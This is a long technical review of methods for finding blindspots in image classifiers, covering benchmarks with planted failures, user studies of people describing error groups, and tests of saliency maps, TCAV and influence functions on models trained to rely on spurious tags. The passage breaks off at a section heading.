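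A reader may also mention a feature that is not on the list, such as "a circle near the edge". SpotCheck chooses where to put each object, so the researchers could calculate from the positions whether an image has that feature. They already do this for one feature, whether the square is above or below the middle of the image.

### Results on synthetic images

Plumb and colleagues compared four discovery methods on 100 SpotCheck configurations, each with its own dataset, blindspots and trained model. They gave each method the test images that contained squares and let it return up to ten groups of images.

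| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The standard errors are 0.03 or 0.04 for the discovery rates and 0.01 for the false discovery rates. PlaneSpot's lead over Spotlight is therefore about two standard errors, while its lead over Barlow is far too large to be due to chance.

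These figures assume good settings, which the team chose by trying several on another 20 configurations. A developer without a list of true blindspots can't do that. In the tuning runs, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 when each group had to contain at least 1% or 2% of the images, but only about 0.49 when the minimum was 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings did equally well on average but differed in how well they found blindspots of five, six and seven features, so a single setting may not find all the blindspots in one model.

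SpotCheck sets the number of blindspots independently of their features, so the team could estimate the effect of each. In models with more blindspots, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Evaluations that plant a single blindspot per model therefore probably overstate how well these methods work in practice. Every method except Spotlight also did worse on more specific blindspots, which contain fewer images because each additional feature halves the number.

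All the methods also had more trouble finding blindspots that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle. The kind of feature had less effect on PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, than on Domino and Barlow, which use another network's. A network trained for another purpose may not represent the feature that a blindspot depends on.

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) reused SpotCheck with a subset of its features to test a method called InfEmbed. InfEmbed uses influence functions to group test images that the same training images helped or harmed, on the principle that errors in a group should have the same cause. It had a discovery rate of 0.91, against 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 0.15, against 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is an improvement,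 although the difference in discovery rate is smaller than the uncertainty they give for InfEmbed (0.09), and its false discovery rate is about twice PlaneSpot's. An evaluation that counted only the blindspots found would not have shown the increase in false discoveries.

### Why the methods miss blindspots

Knowing the complete list of blindspots also lets researchers find out why a method failed. For each missed blindspot, Plumb and colleagues sorted its images into four categories. Some images were not in any returned group. Others were in a group that did belong to the blindspot, but there were too few of these images to cover it adequately. Others were in a merged group, made up mostly of images from two or more blindspots. The rest were in impure groups, which contained too many images that the model classifies correctly.

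| Method | Not returned | Found | Merged | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

Merging accounts for at least a third of the images in each row. The merging could come from the embedding, if the network represents two blindspots in the same way, or from the clustering. The team looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations where merging was worst. In eight of them, a person could easily see the blindspots as separate clusters, so the clustering algorithm had joined blindspots that the embedding kept apart.

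The formulas penalize merging much more than splitting. If a group contains 60 images from one blindspot and 40 from another, every image in it is a genuine failure, but its precision is only 0.6, so it adds nothing to the recall for either blindspot and can count as a false discovery. This is reasonable if the reader can't tell what the images have in common. But a reader who notices two kinds of image could write two correct claims, and those claims might score higher than the group. Claims might also score lower than the group, if a reader describes a pure group badly.

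### From drawings to photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each classifier had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. They again flipped the training labels for chosen groups. Some groups were broad, such as "zebras", and others were defined by two objects, such as "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack".

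A classifier trained on photographs does not always learn the blindspot that researchers try to plant. The team kept a model only if its recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted blindspot than outside, and 65 of the 90 models passed. These models were a skewed sample, since the share of their blindspots that were specific fell from 54% when the team planted one to 47% for two and 40% for three. Comparing them by number of blindspots would therefore have confused the effect of having more blindspots with the effect of having broader ones. To separate the two, the team trained another set of models with only broad blindspots and a set with only one blindspot each. The methods still did worse when there were more blindspots and when the blindspots were more specific.

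The team also ran a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. The task was to tell birds from other animals, and the blindspots were kinds of bird, such as chickens.

| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| **Thresholds** ($\lambda_p$, $\lambda_r$) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 |

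PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 0.88 on SpotCheck to 0.48 on COCO, even though the COCO thresholds were much looser. The COCO precision threshold of 0.5 allows half the images in a group to be irrelevant. The drop would presumably have been larger with the same thresholds for both. Part of it may come from the settings, which the team could not tune for individual COCO models, and part from natural blindspots, which do not count toward a method's discovery rate.

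PlaneSpot came first on all three, but its lead on OpenImages is within the margin of error (the standard errors are 0.04 or 0.05). On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad blindspot, but worse when a model had several blindspots. Spotlight, which beat Domino on the drawings, fell far behind it on COCO, partly because Domino's CLIP embedding suits photographs better than coloured shapes. The discovery rates from SpotCheck are therefore poor predictions of what a method will find in photographs, and even the ranking is only partly reliable. The effects of the number and specificity of blindspots carried over to photographs better.

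The 20-point check is also weaker than the one for SpotCheck. Suppose researchers plant the blindspot "zebras", but the model learns to miss only those in long grass, which are 40% of all zebras. Its recall on all zebras might still be 40 points lower than on other animals, so the model passes the check. A method that returned exactly the zebras in long grass would cover 40% of the supposed blindspot, which would count as a miss.

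### Whether planted blindspots resemble natural ones

Wrong labels are an uncommon cause of reported failures. In an appendix, Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 published cases and attribute seven to misleading correlations, five to rare groups and one to noisy labels. SpotCheck's label noise is also extreme, because every label in the blindspot is wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues changed at most 30% of the labels when they planted blindspots through label noise.

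Plumb and colleagues chose their approach because the gentler ones they tried did not work reliably. They tested three alternatives on 50 further SpotCheck configurations:

| Training images in the blindspots | Configurations where the model learned the blindspots |
|---|---|
| Each label wrong with probability 0.5 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Each label wrong with probability 0.3 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Left out of training altogether | 0 of 50 (0%) |

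Flipping every label succeeded each time. The last row is the most surprising, because rare groups are a common cause of natural blindspots, and a group absent from the training data is an extreme case. The network had presumably learned to recognise squares in general, so it had no difficulty with a new combination of colours and textures. In drawings this simple, a classifier may fail only if trained on wrong labels.

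Unlike a classifier that fails naturally, one that has learned from wrong labels has to recognise the blindspot, since it gives the opposite answer there and the right answer everywhere else. This probably makes the blindspot stand out in the classifier's own embedding, which would help PlaneSpot and Spotlight. It could help saliency maps too. If a circle changes the answer from "square" to "no square", the prediction depends on the circle, and a good map should highlight it. The chest X-rays without drains had no such object to highlight.

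Natural blindspots also tend to be less severe and less sharply defined. Accuracy in SpotCheck drops from 99% to nearly zero at the edge of a blindspot. Plumb and colleagues found a more gradual change in a COCO classifier that had trouble with baseball gloves held by people away from a baseball field. Its confidence declined steadily as images got closer to that group, and it was already low for some nearby images that did show a baseball field. A method that finds blindspots with clear boundaries may do much worse on one like this. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether planting blindspots with wrong labels affects how well the methods do.

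Correlations and rare groups are more realistic ways to plant a blindspot. Konforti and colleagues planted one failure in their digit-adding network by colouring red 90% of the images that showed two 1s, and another by reducing the number of images that showed two 2s. Eyuboglu and colleagues built most of their 1,235 test cases in similar ways. But a model may not learn such a blindspot, so researchers need to check each one. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the 886 of these cases that are publicly available and found some supposed blindspots on which the model did better than it did overall. They kept only the worst-performing blindspot in each case.

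On these cases, PlaneSpot came last of four methods. Yu and colleagues report these Precision@10 scores:

| Method | Correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

MCSD, the team's own method, searches for images that have high loss and are close neighbours in the embedding. PlaneSpot came last, the reverse of its result on SpotCheck. The way the blindspots were planted is unlikely to fully explain this, since PlaneSpot also came last on blindspots caused by wrong labels. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings instead of the classifier's own, and they looked mainly at the worst-performing group from each method, whereas SpotCheck gives credit for up to ten. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so coming first on either benchmark is weak evidence that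 a method is the best in general.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried to get a complete list of blindspots, but without using drawings. They simulated a network's predictions instead of training one, making errors frequent inside the planted blindspot and scattering the rest at random. This leaves almost no chance of a second blindspot, even with real photographs. It works for methods like Domino that need only images, labels and predictions. But a simulated model has no layers or gradients, so nobody can compute a saliency map for it. A comparison that includes explanation methods needs a trained network, and for now that means using either SpotCheck's simple drawings or photographs with an incomplete list of blindspots.

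## What people concluded from blindspot discovery output

The user study by Johnson and colleagues provides the best evidence on how often people draw correct conclusions from the groups that blindspot discovery methods return. They knew of no earlier study that tested this. Researchers had usually written their own descriptions of the groups, often from the top three to ten images. Singla and colleagues had asked industry data scientists to write down where a classifier fails, but did not check whether the answers were right.

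### The design of the study

The team trained a ResNet-18 on 15% of COCO and kept 75% of the photographs for testing, so that the methods had a large set to search. To study failures that arise on their own, they planted no blindspots. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot with default settings on five classes (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took each method's top four groups for each class, which gave 20 groups per method. As a baseline, they made 20 groups of random errors, for a total of 60 groups.

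The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each of them described 12 groups, four from each source, and saw a different class for each, so nobody could use what they had learned about giraffes from Domino when describing a group from PlaneSpot. The sources came in random order, and participants didn't know which one had produced a group. Three people described each group, for a total of 180 written hypotheses.

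### How often the claims were correct

A claim counted as correct if the performance gap on newly retrieved images was more than 20 percentage points.

| Source of the groups | Correct claims | Share correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 32 of 44 | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 18 of 51 | 35% | 6.7 points |

Johnson and colleagues report the percentages and an overall total of 70 correct claims out of 136 testable claims. The counts in the table are the ones that fit both the percentages and the total, but the study's appendix gives slightly different numbers of testable claims for the two discovery methods.

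Only Domino did significantly better than random errors (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead of 14 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Domino also did significantly better than random errors at every required gap tested from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot did so only at 30 points.

Domino leads the baseline however the untested claims would have turned out. Even if all 16 of Domino's were wrong and all 9 of the baseline's were right, Domino would have 32 correct claims out of 60 (53%) and the baseline 27 (45%). PlaneSpot's share could be anywhere from 33% to 65%, depending on its untested claims, so its rank is much less certain.

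The significance tests also treat every claim as independent, but three claims about the same group are likely to be right or wrong together. With a more cautious sample size of 20 groups per source, Domino's lead over the baseline falls from about 4 standard errors to about 2.6, which is still unlikely to be chance. The groups all come from one model and five classes, so the percentages could be quite different for another classifier.

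It may seem surprising that people who saw only random errors were right a third of the time. But a random sample of errors does contain information about blindspots, because the kinds of image a model handles badly are over-represented in it. If a kind of image makes up a share $s$ of the class and a share $t$ of the errors, then

$$\text{error rate on that kind} = \text{error rate on the class} \times \frac{t}{s}.$$

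The model in the study missed 24% of airplanes. Suppose 9 of 20 random errors show airplanes at night, so $t$ is about 0.45. If 45% of all airplane photographs were taken at night, the error rate at night would also be 24%. If only 15% were, it would be 72%. Participants had seen 40 random photographs of the class, so they could roughly compare how common night photographs were among the errors and in the class as a whole.

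### Why coherent groups misled readers

The discovery methods returned more coherent groups than random selection of errors did. On average, participants said their description fitted 12.9 of the 20 images from Domino and 12.8 from PlaneSpot, but 8.8 of the random errors. They also rated the groups from both methods as easier to describe.

Within the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, however, Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of matching images and whether a claim was correct. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and the performance gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all claims from the two methods. With about 85 claims, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.14 to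 0.29, so a weak relationship is still possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

The reason is that the calculation for random errors doesn't work for a returned group. Suppose 18 of the 20 images in a group show giraffes behind fences. The algorithm grouped these images because they look alike, so the 18 mostly reflects how well it sorted them. The errors among them could be a large or tiny share of all giraffes behind fences, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) draws the same distinction between the group an algorithm finds and the complete set of images that fit the group's description. It introduces SemSlicer, a tool meant to collect the complete set so that a developer can check the claim.

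The team's measure of coherence may also have hidden part of a real relationship. A vague description such as "a giraffe outdoors" could fit all 20 images and be wrong, while "a giraffe with its head hidden by leaves" might fit only 11 and be right. Readers who wrote vaguely would then have more matching images but fewer correct claims, even if more coherent groups do help. The result shows that researchers shouldn't count matching images instead of testing the claim, but coherence may still be useful, and Johnson and colleagues note that there may be other valid ways to measure it.

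One participant wanted to retrieve other photographs to check how good their description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should deliberately look for counter-evidence. For example, someone who believes that the model misses giraffes behind fences would probably drop the idea after seeing ten such giraffes that the model recognised.

In the questionnaire, participants also estimated the model's accuracy on the kind of image they had described. Comparing these with the measured accuracy would show directly how much a group exaggerates a failure, but the paper does not analyse the estimates.

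### Different readers, different claims

All three readers made the same claim about only 10 of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot (25%), including a PlaneSpot group they all described as broccoli on pizza. Only two readers agreed on another 18 groups, and all three made different claims about the remaining 12 (30%).

These figures depend on what counts as the same claim. The instructions were strict, and treated "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different because a child can be in the picture without eating. But when the two annotators disagreed about a pair of claims, the team was lenient and counted the pair as the same. That gave 48 matching pairs out of 120. Both annotators judged the claims to be the same in only 26 of those pairs, so requiring them to agree would have shown even less agreement between readers.

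Two readers can make different claims about the same group of images and both be right. Konforti and colleagues found that water in the background did not fully explain why their classifier mistook land birds on water for water birds. CB-SLICE also linked these errors to the absence of forest. One reader of such a group might write "land birds on open water" and another "land birds with no trees behind them", and both claims might pass the test.

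An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that overlapping descriptions can reflect the same weakness. They retrained a classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on such images rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on failing groups that shared just one of the two attributes rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. On groups that shared neither, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, probably because the model overfit to the 20 images. The gain on the overlapping groups is small and comes from a single trial.

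People may reasonably describe the same 20 images in different ways, but once somebody has written a description, researchers can measure the model's accuracy on images that fit it. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the disagreement between readers as a reason why error slices have no ground truth. The disagreement is mainly a problem for comparing methods, because if only one person reads each group, a method's score depends heavily on who that person was.

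### Why Domino and PlaneSpot changed places

When Plumb and colleagues planted blindspots in COCO classifiers, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.48 and Domino had 0.38. But in the user study, also on COCO, Domino's groups led to correct claims more often than PlaneSpot's, 73% of the time compared with 49%.

Chance could explain much of this. Each of the two discovery rates has a standard error of 0.05, so PlaneSpot's lead on planted blindspots is only about 1.4 standard errors if the rates are independent. Domino's lead in the user study is larger but falls just short of significance (p = 0.059), and it depends on how the team tested the claims. When they compared the same matching images with the whole class instead of a retrieved sample, the lead shrank from 24 points to 12 (p = 0.47). With contrastive search, the lead was 22 points and was significant (p = 0.03).

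The two experiments also measure different things, so they can rank methods differently without contradicting each other. The user study measured the share of readers' claims that were correct, which can be high even if a method covers few of the model's blindspots. Suppose a model has four blindspots and two methods each return four groups. The first method's groups all concern the same blindspot, and readers describe each one correctly. The second method returns groups for three different blindspots and one useless group. The first method scores 100% for correct claims but has a discovery rate of 25%, while the second scores 75% on both.

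The results may also depend on how the blindspots arose and how many groups readers saw. The planted blindspots came from wrong labels, which probably makes them stand out in the classifier's own embedding and so helps PlaneSpot. The blindspots in the user study arose naturally, and readers saw only the top four groups for each class, so a method would have got no credit for its best groups if it ranked them lower. Readers matched almost exactly the same number of images for both methods and found the groups about equally hard to describe, so there is little evidence that Domino won because its CLIP embedding produces groups that are easier to put into words.

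Neither experiment is strong enough to show which method is better. In a fairer comparison, readers would describe groups from models with planted blindspots, so that researchers could calculate both scores from the same claims.

### Letting people search for failures

In the user study, participants received fixed groups and could not look further. AdaVision, an interactive tool from Gao and colleagues, lets people revise their ideas as they go. A user types a description such as "stop sign" and marks a few of the retrieved photographs as passes or failures. These marks guide the next search. The language model GPT-3 suggests further descriptions.

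The team recruited 40 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 an object detector and 8 a captioning system. Each person worked two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a plain version that searched only by the typed description and made no suggestions. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct kinds of failure with it, compared with one person using the plain version. They also rated the work easier with the full tool, at 3.05 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 4.10 for the plain version.

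People found, among other failures, that the detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and that the classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves. Both versions of the tool were interactive, so the difference between them shows the value of searching near earlier failures, not of involving a person. The study counted the failures people found, which differs from measuring the share of their claims that hold up on new images.

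For that question, Gao and colleagues ran a separate comparison with Domino. They took 30 descriptions from AdaVision and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, which differed in the program that wrote the captions. They then measured how often two classifiers failed on new images that fitted each description:

| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain captions ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
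| Domino, captions by BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions by OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues report that the weaknesses found with AdaVision have two to three times the failure rate of those found with Domino. That matches the figures for ResNet-50, but the ratio is more than three for ViT-H/14, the stronger classifier. AdaVision's failure rates exceed those for plain captions by an average of 27 points on one model and 41 on the other, above the 20 points required in the user study. Domino's exceed them by 5 to 10 points. AdaVision's users had worked only with ViT-H/14, so the high failure rate on ResNet-50 suggests that the two models share some of these weaknesses.

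The comparison is still a poor guide to what people would conclude from Domino's groups, because no person described them. Many of the machine-written captions made no sense or didn't mention the right object, and the team left these out of the averages. Domino also had only roughly six errors per class from which to form five groups, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class and the failure rate was about 11%. AdaVision's users could search 5 billion images, and the team kept the five descriptions with the most failures for each class. One of the researchers ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. The results do show that searching beyond a small test set can reveal much worse failures, at least for a classifier that makes few errors on the test set.

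### Human studies since 2023

Later studies have involved more experienced people, but they give less evidence about whether the conclusions are correct. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that groups an object detector's errors, writes an explanation for each group and lets the user search for other groups. Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance and autonomous driving each used it for half an hour while thinking aloud. They noticed problems that students might have missed. For example, one pointed out that some of a car detector's supposed false alarms were real cars that the annotators had failed to label, and also found a cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not returned as a group.

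Nobody tested the engineers' conclusions on new images, and some of the conclusions rest on very few errors. One engineer suspected that snow caused failures, searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted the cutoff to form a group of images on which the model had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 (3 cars detected, 8 missed and 5 false alarms). Snow may well be a problem, but the engineer could see the errors while choosing the cutoff and could easily have included images that supported the idea, so the claim needs a separate test.

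The machine-written explanations could also be misleading. The explanation for one group was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely the towels and pillows hid part of the dog. Two of the engineers found that the explanations could be superficial. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports a similar problem with Domino, which found groups with high error rates but often described them too generically to show what was distinctive about them.

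In *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) present another interactive tool, which suggests possible causes for each group of errors and lets users check them by searching for related images. They evaluated it through expert interviews on three computer vision tasks. Interviews like these can show whether professionals find a tool useful, but the 2023 study is still the better guide to how often a tool leads them to a false belief, which interviews can't show.

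The study tested students on images of everyday things, which limits how far the result applies. Almost anyone can recognise a giraffe or a plate of broccoli, but it took a radiologist to notice that the missed cases of collapsed lung had no chest drain. Students might have written nothing useful about those X-rays. Specialists might do better than the students, or they might be quicker to see a familiar pattern that isn't the cause. Johnson and colleagues expect that people with knowledge of a field could interpret the groups differently, but they did not test any such people.

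The study also had no condition in which people used saliency maps or any other explanation. It shows that Domino's groups helped more than random errors, but not whether either would help more than saliency maps. *AttributionScanner* (2024) combines the two kinds of output. It groups images by the model's behaviour and shows what the model relied on in each group. Its use cases on two benchmark datasets illustrate how a developer might use both, but they don't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the groups.

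## What saliency maps and other explanations have revealed

Researchers who study explanations usually plant a fault in a model, then check whether an explanation points to it or whether people who see the explanation trust the model less. They have rarely asked people to write down where a model fails, so their results can't be compared with the 73% of correct claims that readers made from Domino's groups. The results do show what information saliency maps would give a reader.

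### Models trained to rely on a tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already know about. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, every "pre-puberty" training image carried a hospital's initials.

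Before testing any explanation, the team measured how far each model relied on the signal. They took images that had no signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big).$$

If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 92 of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.92. The team called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if the score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal. A faulty model has a severe blindspot because it will misclassify most X-rays from other age groups that carry the tag. "Teenagers' hands with a hospital tag" would be a correct written hypothesis.

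For saliency maps, the team compared pairs of images with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it to calculate three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
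- Cause for concern compares the maps of the faulty and the sound model on images without the tag. A high value is bad, because someone who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the maps of the two models on tagged images. A high value is bad here too, because the sound model then looks as if it relied on the tag. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

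These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, was the best at marking a tag the model used, but it also raised the most false alarms.

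The most damaging result is the false alarms, in which the maps highlighted the tag even though the model ignored it. On dog breeds, the gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The maps probably highlight the tag partly because it is a sharp, high-contrast object.

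The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different on untagged X-rays. Only Guided Backprop's maps were nearly the same. The difference in the other maps may not help a developer, who has no sound model to compare with. The tag may not be the cause either, since two sound models could also produce different maps.

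Blur was harder to detect than the tag. Known-signal detection ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the tasks and methods, so even someone who suspected the blur would have found little evidence of it in the maps. Another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, so these figures warrant some caution.

TCAV did better on false alarms. When the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV's scores separated faulty models from sound ones, but it failed on the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference. With so few concepts, that test could easily have missed a real one. Still, a developer would have no reason to expect a score for the wrist to reveal a hospital tag. The team also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts,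 so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and did not work for stripes or blur.

When the model relied on the tag, influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top, but only if the test image also had the tag. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share was also higher for the faulty models, so a developer using the check might have trusted those models more.

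### Whether people notice a fault without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

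| What people saw | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a hint, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model under any method. With a hint, only TCAV users rejected it. That is understandable, since the hint led participants to ask whether the model relied on a particular signal, and a TCAV score measures the model's sensitivity to a named signal.

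Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong. Influence functions seem to have lowered confidence in both models equally, which doesn't help people find a fault.

A rating of 3 could also come from someone who noticed the fault but decided that it didn't matter much. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, suggests that this happens. Fifty-four people judged dog-breed classifiers for a fictional company, including one that relied on the background. Most of them said that the maps for this model highlighted an unexpected part of the picture. Yet its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three saliency methods, and some people still recommended it. Participants rejected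 a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A written hypothesis reduces this ambiguity because it records what the reader noticed separately from how much they mind it.

For a fair comparison, researchers must not tell participants what to look for. "Does this model rely on the tag?" is a much easier question than "Where does this model fail?", and only the second resembles the developer's problem. Instructions can also give hints. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants in a user study that a classifier may learn to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, then asked them to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant. The researchers had added some possibly spurious concepts to one model's list. This design suits a study of how people remove known kinds of fault, but the same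 instructions would give explanations an advantage in a comparison of discovery tools.

### Where the maps have helped

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of saliency maps. The study tested 1,150 people on three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the model's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. The utility score is the accuracy of people who had seen maps divided by the accuracy of people who hadn't, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

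| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| A map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. Grad-CAM, Occlusion (which covers parts of an image and records how the score changes) and SmoothGrad all improved people's predictions significantly. A map unrelated to the model did not, so the benefit did not come just from people paying more attention when shown a heatmap.

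The task here was quite different from the one in the study of 200 people, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A snowy background fills much of the picture, and half of the predictions that people saw were wrong, so they had both a visible cue and examples of its effect. They only had to work out a rule, without deciding whether it disqualified the model. Saliency maps can evidently help people on their own discover a bias when it is large and easy to see.

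None of the maps helped with the two kinds of fox, the case closest to looking for blindspots. The model was an ordinary ImageNet classifier with no planted bias, and the team chose the pair because the model often confused the two animals. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model uses but not what the model responds to there. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to its shape, size or colour. To check this, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes in each pair were, and found that the maps were less useful where the regions looked more alike. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three pairs of classes. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025), a thesis that includes these experiments, likewise concludes that the maps are good enough to find biases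 in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

More recent work has found ways around some of the difficulties. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier for cats and automobiles whose training pictures of automobiles all had a small white marker in the top-left corner. On marked images, the map's peak fell on the marker 96% of the time with a gradient map and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. Even on images without the marker, Grad-CAM's peak fell in the same corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. A developer who saw the same empty corner highlighted in many pictures would have good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing about the marker. But the result depends on the marker always being in the same place, and an empty corner doesn't show what the classifier learned to look for there. The textbook says that such tools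 reveal a shortcut only to someone who knows to check.

Spurious signals that change position or appear in few images are harder to spot by scrolling through maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions and adds up the saliency in each kind of region, producing a table that covers many images and does not depend on position. The table revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, both in a synthetic dataset made from ImageNet and in a set of real photographs. However, the division into regions has to pick out the signal. ACE's failed to do this with the hospital tag, and a blurred background would probably never form its own region.

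Another method may help with blindspots that depend on something missing, such as the chest drain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a coloured patch in training images, then examined a patch-free photograph of a sheep that the model had mistaken for a cow. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch because the photograph didn't contain it. The researchers instead found the training image that most influenced this prediction and mapped which of its pixels mattered. The map highlighted the patch. With this method, a developer can start from an ordinary error, whereas the rankings that Adebayo and colleagues tested required a test image containing the signal. One example doesn't establish how often this works, but a comparison with discovery methods should include this type of explanation.

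Researchers can also reduce false alarms by testing the regions that saliency maps highlight. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to locate possible shortcuts, then masks or suppresses those regions in a trained model to see whether its performance changes. If removing a highlighted hospital tag doesn't change performance, the developer can dismiss the tag as a false alarm.

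### Twelve planted triggers

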